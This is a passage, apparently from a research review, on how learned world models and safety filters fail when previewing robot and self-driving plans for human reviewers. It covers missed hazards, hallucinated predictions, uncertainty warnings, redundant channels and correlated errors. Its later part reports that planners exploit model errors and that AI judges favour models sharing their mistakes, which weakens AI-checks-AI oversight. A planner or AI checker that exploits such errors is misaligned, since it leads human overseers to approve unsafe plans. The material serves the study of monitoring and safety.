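The hidden contents don't fully explain such low forecasts. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle. If the arm tilted full and empty bottles in similar ways, a well-calibrated model that couldn't tell them apart should have put the chance of a spill near 50% for a steep tilt. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, a preview that shows one likely future drawn at random would show the reviewer a clean plate about half the time when the bottle is full.

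This gap barely showed in the overall scores. On 16-step predictions from recorded data, the colour-only model classified about 98% of the rice outcomes correctly, roughly the same as the model with touch. Most of those moments were easy, so the average is a poor measure of accuracy in the few seconds before a spill.

The researchers then set the colour-only filter to refuse motions with a predicted spill chance above 2%, and the filter with touch to refuse those above 24%. With a full bottle, both filters let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed the motion in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch. The lower threshold made the colour-only system safer by making it refuse most motions, since it still couldn't distinguish full bottles from empty ones.

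### Invented futures

A model can also add things that aren't there. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for a prediction that looks plausible but has diverged from reality. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on video from 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of hallucination.

The first comes from the encoder and decoder. Given a maze that was not in its training data, the model could reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze that was. The prediction then continued as if those walls were real. A reviewer would see a clear path that actually runs into a wall. Unlike the kitchen chair, which leaves a gap in the picture, the real wall is replaced by a convincing but false layout.

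In the second kind, the predicted future hardly depends on the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffled the actions among recordings and measured how much worse the predictions became. If the error barely rises, the model is producing a typical video rather than the consequences of the given plan. This is especially harmful in a preview because a safe plan and a dangerous one will produce nearly the same pictures.

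The third kind is a physically impossible event that appears as the prediction gets longer. In Pong, for example, the ball jumped back into play after a point. *MEND* (2026) describes a similar failure in which, by the 17th step, the predicted agent was in a part of the maze that the real agent never visited.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the training data. Their model scored 38.3 decibels when reconstructing images from familiar tasks, but only 17.3 on ten tasks left out of training. Each ten-decibel drop means ten times the squared error, so the error was more than a hundred times larger on the new tasks. The model's predictions for those tasks were also less accurate than repeating the last frame. After further training that included 50 recordings of human play for each new task, the reconstruction score rose to 37.1 decibels and the predictions became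 more accurate than the repeated frame.

This is good evidence that broader training data reduces invention, at least in simulation and at this modest size. But the claim that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue" doesn't extend to omissions in general. Pendharkar's patch was in every training image, and thousands more colour images of wax would not record its temperature.

Training data can also have gaps in how the world behaves, not just in how it looks. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The model kept predicting the old, shorter movements. In their example, safety filters from earlier research relied on those predictions and let the car hit an obstacle.

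### Why planners find the model's optimistic errors

The errors described so far occur when a model predicts the outcome of a given plan. A planner makes the problem worse because it searches many plans and presents the one with the best predicted outcome. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls a planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model".

Let the true cost of plan i be cᵢ and the model's error be eᵢ, so that the predicted cost is

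ĉᵢ = cᵢ + eᵢ

A plan can have a low predicted score, where lower is better, because it is good or because the model underestimated its score. Suppose 300 plans all have a true score of 10, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but the lowest of the 300 predictions will typically be about 7.1. The planner will choose that plan and predict an improvement of 2.9 that doesn't exist. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, which usually makes the underestimate smaller in practice but doesn't reverse it.

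Missed hazards can lead a planner to choose dangerous plans even more directly. If the shuttle has 1,000 possible routes and 100 run through an obstacle, a model might miss the danger on five of those and reject the other 95. Only 0.6% of the 905 routes that the model rates as safe are then dangerous. But if driving straight through an obstacle is quicker than going round it, those five may be the fastest routes left. In that case, a planner that selects the fastest route will pick one of them every time. A miss rate measured on randomly chosen plans would therefore badly understate the danger in the plans that reach a reviewer.

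Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this kind of failure in published world models. In one task, an agent had to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new sequences near those, and repeated the process. The researchers ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

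The search solved 122 of the 148 problems at some point, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach its goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. The predictions for failed plans didn't look odd either, since all but one ended in a state as close to the training data as a real frame would be. A reviewer who saw the predicted ending would probably have approved the plan.

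The effect varied across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved along the way, and the other six lost at most 8%. The room task was unusual because some position labels in its training data didn't match the images. Success rose to 82% after the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, so bad data that the planner had learned to exploit caused much of the problem there.

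A stronger search method does not always exploit a model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on the same learned models, and all of them overestimated their results by similar amounts. The planner that used only gradients overestimated slightly more than the others when it planned 20 or 30 steps ahead. The researchers found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with random sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone did. Many systems also carry out only the first part of a plan before observing the world and planning again, which limits how much errors can build up. This helps less when a reviewer approves a whole plan in advance.

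### Side effects on things the model does not contain

A plan can succeed at its task and still do damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) uses "negative side effects" for undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. Its examples include a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal mess and spread it around the house as it went on cleaning, and a self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks nearby pedestrians. Both machines may be following the best plan according to their models, which don't include spreading mess or soaking pedestrians among the consequences.

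One of their examples, a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, can be worked through with numbers. Suppose the direct route is six metres long and crosses four metres of rug, while the route around the rug is nine metres. The designer wants a clean rug, so the cost of a plan includes a penalty of λ for each metre of rug that the box dirties:

cost = distance + λ × metres dirtied

The direct route has a true penalty of 6 + 4λ and the detour has a penalty of 9, so the robot should take the detour whenever λ is more than 0.75. But the planner counts only the dirt its model predicts. If the model has no variable for dirt, it predicts none for either route. The planner then calculates the direct route's penalty as 6 + λ × 0 = 6, however large the designer makes λ.

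| What the model contains | What the preview shows | Can the penalty change the route? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rug nor dirt | The box crossing a bare floor | No |
| The rug but not dirt | The box crossing a rug that stays clean | No |
| The rug and dirt | The box leaving a dirty trail | Yes, if λ is above 0.75 |

The first preview is useful only to a reviewer who remembers where the rug is. The second predicts the wrong consequence but is still useful, because a reviewer who knows that the box is dirty can work out what will happen to the rug. The third shows the damage, so the reviewer could object even if the designer had forgotten the penalty altogether. A missing penalty is therefore much easier to catch in a preview than a missing variable.

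Some methods try to prevent side effects by restricting which features of the environment a robot may change, or by having it ask a person about features it is unsure of. These methods can work well to protect a vase, but only if the model represents it, because the robot can't ask about a feature it has no variable for.

People can also report the damage afterwards. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe another approach in which the robot turns such feedback into a penalty and may give up a fixed amount of efficiency to avoid the side effect. If the owner allows three extra metres, the robot can take the detour. It needs to recognise the conditions that lead to the dirt, though it doesn't need to detect the dirt. If its model contains only positions on the floor, the penalty will attach to those positions. When the owner moves the rug, the robot will avoid the bare floor where the rug used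 to be and may push the box across the rug.

Feedback also comes only after the system has left a dirty trail on the rug. That may be acceptable for a rug, but the researchers warn that their method is unsuitable for safety-critical effects because it prioritizes completing the task.

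## Warnings a system can give about its own uncertainty

If a robot's model has a variable for dirt, its preview can show a 30% chance that the box will dirty the rug. Without that variable, the robot can't calculate a probability, so the preview shows a clean rug and no warning. The shuttle has the same problem with the kitchen chair, which isn't in its object list.

Researchers have tried to cover gaps in a world model indirectly, with warnings based on how unfamiliar a situation is to the model or how far its recent predictions were from what happened. In experiments, these warnings helped robots avoid many failures that the model alone did not predict. They help much less when the encoder drops a hazard, because the hazard may not affect either measure.

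### Showing doubt on the screen

Suppose a parked van hides part of the road, starting ten metres ahead of the shuttle. If the screen hatches the cells that Autoware's grid marks as unknown, the attendant can check whether the planned speed allows for a child stepping out. With one second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the shuttle can stop within those ten metres only if it is travelling at about 24 km/h or less. A plan to pass the van at 50 km/h is therefore too fast, whether or not a child is there.

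Much of the uncertainty about a moving object is about where it will go. A screen could draw every path that Autoware predicts for an object, with thicker lines for the likelier ones, but it would still omit any path the software didn't predict. In Tempe, a display of several paths along the lane might have looked suitably cautious without including the crossing that Herzberg was making. Displaying confidence values leaves a similar gap, because a box can fade as the detector's score falls, but the software deletes the object once the score is below the threshold.

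Predicted video has no list of objects, so it needs a different treatment. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a second network to read a video model's internal features and estimate q, the probability that each small patch of a predicted frame is accurate. In one version, training minimises the Brier score, (q − y)², where y is 1 for an accurate patch and 0 for an inaccurate one. If patches of some kind are accurate with probability p, the average score is

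p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so overstating or understating the confidence makes it worse. The system then colours doubtful patches of the video red. In one video, it coloured the area where the video model had invented a carrot for a robot arm to pick up. In another, it coloured the areas hidden behind the arm.

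Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the red patches are the wrong ones. If 2% of patches are wrong, a network that gives every patch a confidence of 98% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors. Mei and colleagues' network does better, but the correlation between its confidence and error was only −0.37 in one version and −0.17 in another, where −1 would be perfect. Training also measures accuracy by comparing encoded versions of the predicted and real frames, so if the encoder drops a small object from both, the patch counts as accurate.

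Hansen and Wang obtain warnings from a world model without any extra training. One of their signals decodes a predicted latent state ẑ into an image, encodes that image again, and measures the change:

‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖

Here D is the decoder. A corrupted scene tends to change on this round trip through the decoder and encoder. Another signal is the spread among predictions repeated with different random numbers. On 9,000 test sequences, the signals had a correlation of about 0.8 with the error in the predicted video, which is strong enough to be useful, though the sequences came from tasks in the training data. *MEND* uses a grid-shaped latent state, which would let a display show which region is doubtful. But if the encoder drops chairs from a road scene, the decoder draws an empty road, which the encoder turns back into nearly the same numbers, so the round-trip signal stays low.

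### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes UNISafe, a safety filter that avoids situations its world model has not learned to predict. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy first train the world model, then use the same recordings to train a group of extra predictors (an ensemble), each starting from different random values. Given a latent state and an action, each predictor outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for the next latent state.

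Where the recordings are plentiful, the predictors learn nearly the same answer. Where they are scarce, the data leave the answer open and the predictors tend to differ. UNISafe measures the disagreement as

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H is a form of entropy, which is larger for a more spread-out prediction. The subtraction removes randomness that all the predictors agree on. For two one-dimensional predictions with the same spread σ and means a distance D apart, the formula works out as

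u = ln [2 / (1 + exp(−D² / 4σ²))]

If the means are equal, u is zero no matter how wide the predictions are. It is about 0.12 when the means are one σ apart and 0.67 when they are four σ apart.

Next, the researchers use held-out recordings to set a threshold for u. For each recording, they find the level that u exceeds in only a small share of the steps, say 10%. They then choose a threshold at least as high as most of these levels. With 100 recordings, choosing the 96th smallest level gives a 95% probability that the threshold will also be high enough for a new recording of the same kind. This procedure, called conformal prediction, limits how often familiar situations set off a warning, but not how often dangerous situations fail to set one off.

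The filter treats any predicted step above the threshold as a failure, just like a predicted collision, and intervenes while the robot can still avoid both.

UNISafe scores each step as well as the state it leads to, because a model can turn an unfamiliar event into a familiar-looking result. In one example, a model trained without recordings of a car entering a forbidden area predicted that a car driving into it would jump to a safe place. In a test whose training data contained no failures, a filter that judged only the predicted states detected 56% of the unsafe situations, while UNISafe detected 95%. UNISafe's result depended heavily on the threshold, and raising it by 0.3 cut the detection rate to 43%.

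In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Same kind of filter, no uncertainty measure | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
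| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, shared randomness left in | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

With the warning, the filter prevented a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter, but it intervened about five times as often. Leaving in the shared randomness made the robot slightly safer but much less useful.

Disagreement among predictors can also fade when a reviewer most needs the warning. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, trained world models on four simulated movement tasks, added five predictors to each, and compared 50-step predictions with what the simulator did under the same actions. When predictions started from unfamiliar situations, disagreement began high but soon fell to its usual level, while the error kept growing. The predictions had drifted towards situations common in the training data, where the predictors agree.

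A preview that coloured each step by disagreement would therefore look most reliable near the end, where it is least accurate. Keeping the highest warning so far on screen for the rest of the prediction would help, and UNISafe's filter similarly judges a plan by its worst step. But from familiar starting points, disagreement stayed low throughout, even as errors built up.

### Comparing each prediction with the next observation

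Cao and Bansal measure the model's errors directly. At each step, their filter encodes the new observation as z and compares it with ẑ, the latent state that the model predicted for that moment:

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

The filter uses the stored errors to choose a search radius, and larger errors give a larger radius. It then finds the latent state with the lowest safety value within that radius of the next prediction, and intervenes if that value is too low.

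The filter sets the radius at a percentile of its past errors, so that new errors exceed it in a share α of steps, 20% in the experiments. After each step it adjusts a working target:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, as in the experiments, a miss lowers the target by 4 percentage points and any other step raises it by 1. Starting from a target of 20%, one miss moves the radius only from the 80th percentile of past errors to the 84th. Five misses in a row, which take a third of a second at the real robot's 15 steps per second, lower the target to zero and raise the radius to its maximum.

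In an example with a slippery zone, e rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the crash, because its predictors had all been trained on recordings without the zone and gave the same wrong distance.

The researchers also compared four filters on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed successful and failed throws in 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter both rescued many of the failed throws. When the researchers delayed the observations by two thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued 50% fewer than the new one.

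In a simulation with changed conditions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it repeatedly flagged the arm's situation as unfamiliar, so the arm often stalled. The new filter had slightly more failures but finished the task more often.

This method could also improve a preview. In that simulation, the arm carried a globe past a vase, and Cao and Bansal decoded both the ordinary prediction and the worst state the search found, which showed the vase toppling. A reviewer who saw both pictures would know to watch for the vase falling.

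The method's guarantee is weak. With the settings used for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that prediction errors exceed the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks in longer runs. The guarantee covers only these errors, not accidents.

A system also detects a surprise only after the event has begun. If ice cuts the shuttle's braking from 7 m/s² to 1 m/s², the filter may detect wheel slip within a fraction of a second, but the distance needed to stop from 50 km/h has already grown from 14 metres to about 96. The warning is useful on an empty road, but it probably comes too late at a junction.

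### Predicting the worst plausible outcome

The same action can turn out well or badly for reasons the cameras can't show. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The egg may land properly or flip over, depending on the oil on the spatula. A model trained on both outcomes predicts a spread of next states, and an ordinary filter evaluates the action by the average.

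LUCID trains a separate network to push each prediction towards the worst outcome, and trains the robot's fallback actions to cope with that outcome. The altered prediction has to stay close to the original, and the resulting state has to resemble the training data. Held-out recordings determine how strict these limits are.

LUCID's error rates depend heavily on the permitted distance from the original prediction. In a simulation of a car that drifted at random, LUCID wrongly flagged 2% of safe states and missed 7% of unsafe ones. Doubling the permitted distance raised the false alarm rate to 73%, and halving it raised the miss rate to 27%.

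With the real egg, the researchers replayed 50 recordings on three spatula surfaces, and LUCID cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Using it to choose among eight possible actions at a time raised the success rate from 35% to 70%, though each method had only 20 trials.

LUCID could also help with the opaque bottle of rice, where one randomly drawn prediction may show a clean plate. The model has seen full bottles spill, so a search for the worst plausible outcome should find the spill. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that the search can't find outcomes the model never learned to represent.

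The table shows how each method should respond to four hazards, judging by how it works.

| Hazard | Ensemble disagreement | Error in the last prediction | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A movement unlike those in the training data | Usually warns in advance | Warns once predictions fail | May miss it |
| Ice that looks like a wet road | No warning | Warns once the wheels slip | Warns if the training data included slipping |
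| An opaque bottle that may be full | Little warning | Warns once rice appears | Shows a spill |
| A chair that the encoder drops | No warning | No warning before impact | No warning |

UNISafe gives little warning about the bottle because its predictors can all output a 50% chance of a spill, and the formula subtracts that shared uncertainty.

None of the three methods can warn about the chair, because their warnings depend only on latent states and actions, like the safety filters in the proof by Mootz, Amani and Akhavian. The encoder also leaves the chair out when it encodes the next image, so the prediction of an empty lane appears correct.

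Comparing the camera image with the model's reconstruction of it could reveal such a loss, because the original image has not passed through the encoder. Seo and colleagues list reconstruction among the existing ways to detect unfamiliar situations. The white ball in the earlier example adds only 0.0022 to the average error of the whole image, but 9 / 64 ≈ 0.14 to the average over an eight-by-eight tile that contains it. A display could outline the tiles with the largest errors, although it would probably outline leaves and reflections too.

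### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

Showing uncertainty is meant to prevent misplaced trust. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues explain in *Automation transparency* (2018) that drivers who don't realise automation can fail are less aware in critical situations and drive less safely after an emergency takeover.

The evidence on such displays is mixed. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) summarises earlier studies of automated cars. In one, a simple human-like symbol for uncertainty increased trust and awareness of the situation. In another, drawing the car's own planned path increased trust, but drawing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental workload. Paths with several branches would probably increase it further.

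*Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) found that people rated displays of predictions worse than displays of detected objects or planned manoeuvres. People who disliked a display also judged the vehicle less capable, so a designer who wants a car to seem competent has a reason to leave the predictions out. The study also found signs that people trusted automated vehicles too much in general.

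People may still want to see how uncertain a system is about specific things. In *Effect of Visualization of Pedestrian Intention Recognition*, 15 people in virtual reality compared five ways of showing what a pedestrian was about to do. They preferred symbols that were drawn over the scene and had three levels of clarity to versions that had two levels or appeared on a tablet.

An uncertainty display should raise people's trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong. Preferences and trust ratings don't show whether people use the information well. Suppose reviewers without the display intervene in 20% of scenes, whether or not the preview is wrong. If the display raises this to 40% for correct and wrong previews alike, it has only made them intervene more often. If it raises the rate to 60% when the preview is wrong and leaves it at 20% otherwise, it has helped them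 recognize wrong previews. Researchers could measure this by replaying scenes with known errors, with and without the display.

### The cost of frequent warnings

A threshold that works for a filter may give a person too many false warnings. If UNISafe's threshold lets up to 10% of steps in familiar recordings exceed it, a system that runs ten steps a second could produce about one false warning a second. A filter can handle that by adjusting the robot's movements, but a person would soon ignore the warnings or switch them off.

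Rarer warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. In the earlier example of 10,000 scenes in normal light, the model missed ten hazards. Suppose an uncertainty warning appears in six of those ten scenes and in 2% of the 9,900 scenes without a hazard. The attendant gets 204 warnings, and 198 are false. But the chance of a missed hazard is 2.9% after a warning and 0.04% when the preview is clear and no warning appears, so a look at the road is about 70 times as valuable after a warning.

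The danger is that attendants will stop looking at other times, because an uncertainty display with nothing on it is another empty display. If each look has a 50% chance of revealing a missed hazard in time, an attendant who looks up in every scene will catch about five of the ten. One who looks up only after a warning will catch about three, which is worse than having no warnings at all. If the attendant keeps looking up in every scene, and the warnings prompt a more careful search that succeeds 90% of the time, the number rises to about seven:

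6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5 = 7.4

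## Checking a plan against a second, independent model

None of those warnings can reveal the kitchen chair, because the software calculates all of them from a latent state that lacks it. A second encoder reading the same camera image might represent the chair, and a second set of sensors might detect it even if the camera doesn't.

Running a plan through the planner's own model again can expose a programming error in the planner. But the model will again predict no collision, because the planner chose the plan based on that prediction.

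### A safety filter with its own encoder

Mootz and colleagues compared the two kinds of check in a simulated maze. A planner steered a ball towards a goal, and the researchers put one block in a random place in each trial. The software received camera images that showed the block, along with the ball's position and velocity, which did not reveal it.

A safety filter checked each action and, if it rejected one, made the ball brake. An action counted as hazardous if the ball would touch a wall or the block, either during the action or while braking afterwards. The researchers recorded 3,000 trials of random actions, labelled each action as safe or hazardous, and built three filters. The first used the latent state of the planner's world model, which they had trained without the labels. The second used a version of that model also trained to predict the labels. The third used a separate encoder,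 trained only on the labels, which summarised each scene in 20 numbers instead of the planner's 192.

Each filter gave every action a danger score and refused any that scored above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction, the method UNISafe used to limit false warnings. Here they applied it to 598 held-out hazards, so each filter had less than a 2% chance of accepting a new hazard of the same kind.

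They also made 600 pairs of scenes to test whether each filter could detect the block. The ball, its velocity and the proposed action were identical within a pair. Only the block's position differed, so the action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Hazards accepted, all causes | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
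| Hazards accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

When the filter used the planner's encoder, it made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs, refusing the action in 484 and accepting it in 116. The images in each pair differed, but their latent states were almost identical, so the encoder had left out the block, as in the earlier proof about scenes that share a latent state.

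The overall miss rate gave no hint of this. If the filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, the block can have caused only about 12% of all hazards at most:

0.018 / 0.153 ≈ 0.12

The filter met its 2% limit because it was very accurate about the walls, which never moved. A developer who tested only the total would have approved all three filters.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of trials and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, the planner still reached 72%, and the ball hit a wall in 6% of trials and the block in 1%. The other two filters, which couldn't reliably detect the block, braked so often that the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything in more than 60% of trials with a reachable goal.

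The researchers explain the refusals by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to stop the hazard. With the planner's encoder, 96% to 97% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 44% to 46% for the separate encoder. The deployed filters could make finer distinctions than one decision per cell, but this measure needs only labelled recordings, so developers could use it to compare encoders before building anything.

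The separate encoder mattered most when the safety requirement was strict. When the filters could accept up to 20% of hazards, all three refused about 4% of safe actions. When they could accept only 0.2%, the filter with the planner's encoder refused 67% of safe actions and the one with the separate encoder refused 28%.

The experiment covers one simulated environment and one world model. Separate training may not account for the whole difference, because the separate encoder also used a different type of neural network and the researchers trained it three times but the other two only once. Its success also depended on its labels, since training only on collisions would not reward an encoder for retaining information about a wet floor. The separate encoder used the same images as the planner, so it could not have detected a block outside the camera's view.

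The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, but a planner selects its actions. In the earlier example of 1,000 routes, the shuttle's model missed the danger on five routes, which were also the fastest. Suppose a second model has a 5% chance of missing the danger on each of the five, independently. It catches the fastest route 95% of the time. But if the planner answers every refusal by submitting the next-fastest route, the chance that one of the five gets through rises to

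1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A designer can reduce this risk by limiting how often the planner may retry. Training the planner to satisfy the second model would increase the risk, because the planner would learn to exploit the errors of both models.

### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Tempe Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system had its own radar and camera. It could warn the driver of an imminent collision and brake if the driver didn't respond, but Uber's software switched the system off whenever the car was driving itself.

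After the crash, Volvo simulated what this system would have done. According to the NTSB, the company used video of the crash to create 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated system detected her on a collision path from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. Even when the driver did not respond, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 variations, because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph), compared with 63 km/h in the real crash.

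The warning might also have helped. At 19.3 metres a second, a driver with 2.5 seconds' notice has about 48 metres in which to stop. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 27 metres, which leaves about 1.1 seconds to react. That is tight for someone looking at a phone, but the operator in Tempe had no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it shows that the system would have had time to act if it detected Herzberg, but not how likely it was to detect a person in dark clothes at night. In the IIHS tests described earlier, two cars with similar systems failed to slow for a pedestrian dummy in reflective clothing. Volvo had also designed its pedestrian detection for speeds up to 69 km/h (43 mph), about the speed of Uber's car when the braking would have begun. The simulation always had Herzberg walk in a straight line at a constant speed, which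 makes a path easy to predict, though she seems to have walked in much the same way on the night.

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. And Volvo had not designed the brake module to decide which system should have priority if both sent commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on rules for priority. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

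### How often two channels miss the same hazard

In engineering, a "channel" is a set of sensors and software that can detect a hazard by itself. If two channels each miss 1% of hazards, and their misses are independent, only 0.01% of hazards get past both.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, examine what happens when misses are not independent. Let p be the miss rate of each channel and ρ the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the channels always miss the same hazards. Then

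P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Both channels miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 0.26% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses 11 times as common as they would be with independent channels. The second channel is still worth having, since it reduces the miss rate from 1% to 0.11%.

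Two channels can be correlated without sharing any parts, simply because some scenes are hard for both. In the earlier example, a model missed 10% of hazards in normal light and 80% in glare, and glare affected 5% of scenes. Give a second channel the same miss rates, and assume that within each kind of light the two miss independently. Each channel then misses 13.5% of hazards overall. If their misses were independent overall too, they would both miss 1.8% of hazards, but the actual figure is

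0.95 × 0.1² + 0.05 × 0.8² ≈ 4.2%

That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. A radar that glare doesn't affect would do much more good here than another camera.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between neural networks that classified small images of letters, animals and vehicles. Pairs trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data reduced the range to 0.57 to 0.66, while giving them different structures made almost no difference. When the researchers showed each network a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a simple stand-in for separate sensors, the average correlation was about 0.25. These were toy tasks with high error rates, so the exact figures probably don't apply to cars. But they suggest that giving a second network different inputs makes it more independent than giving a different network the same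 image.

The researchers also trained networks to avoid each other's errors. A mild version of this training slightly improved the pair's combined accuracy. Pushing the correlation on letters below 0.3 cut the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Proving that two channels are nearly independent takes a great deal of data. To justify a joint miss rate near 0.01%, a developer has to show that the correlation is no more than about 0.01. By the researchers' approximation, that takes

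(1.645 / 0.01)² ≈ 27,000

test cases, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing both channels together and finding no joint miss takes about 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000. The developer therefore saves almost nothing by testing the channels separately and then proving their independence.

### Separate authors who make the same mistakes

In the classic 1986 experiment on this problem, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Some engineers hoped that a majority vote among such programs would be far more reliable than any one of them.

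The researchers ran each of the 27 programs on a million random test cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas the researchers' formula for independent failures predicts about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had misunderstood the same geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Neither mistake came from an unclear specification, and programs from both universities shared faults.

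Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claimed only that the failures of these programs were not independent, so a calculation that assumes independence may overstate reliability. It did not claim that using several programs never helps. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

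In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many of them made the same error of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that encloses them. Changing the programming language or the company behind the model often didn't prevent this error.

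Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three deciding by majority. Much of this gain came from one very poor program with 10,469 failures, without which the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing errors that few programs make, but when two of the three programs share a mistake, they outvote the correct one.

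The same problem affects proposals to have one AI model check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

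A checker that shares a planner's misconceptions will tend to approve the planner's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model scored 41%. After controlling for accuracy, the researchers found that all nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

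Adding more models of this kind soon stops helping. If N estimates have errors with an average correlation ρ, averaging them is worth only as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. Thirty such estimates are therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 1.7.

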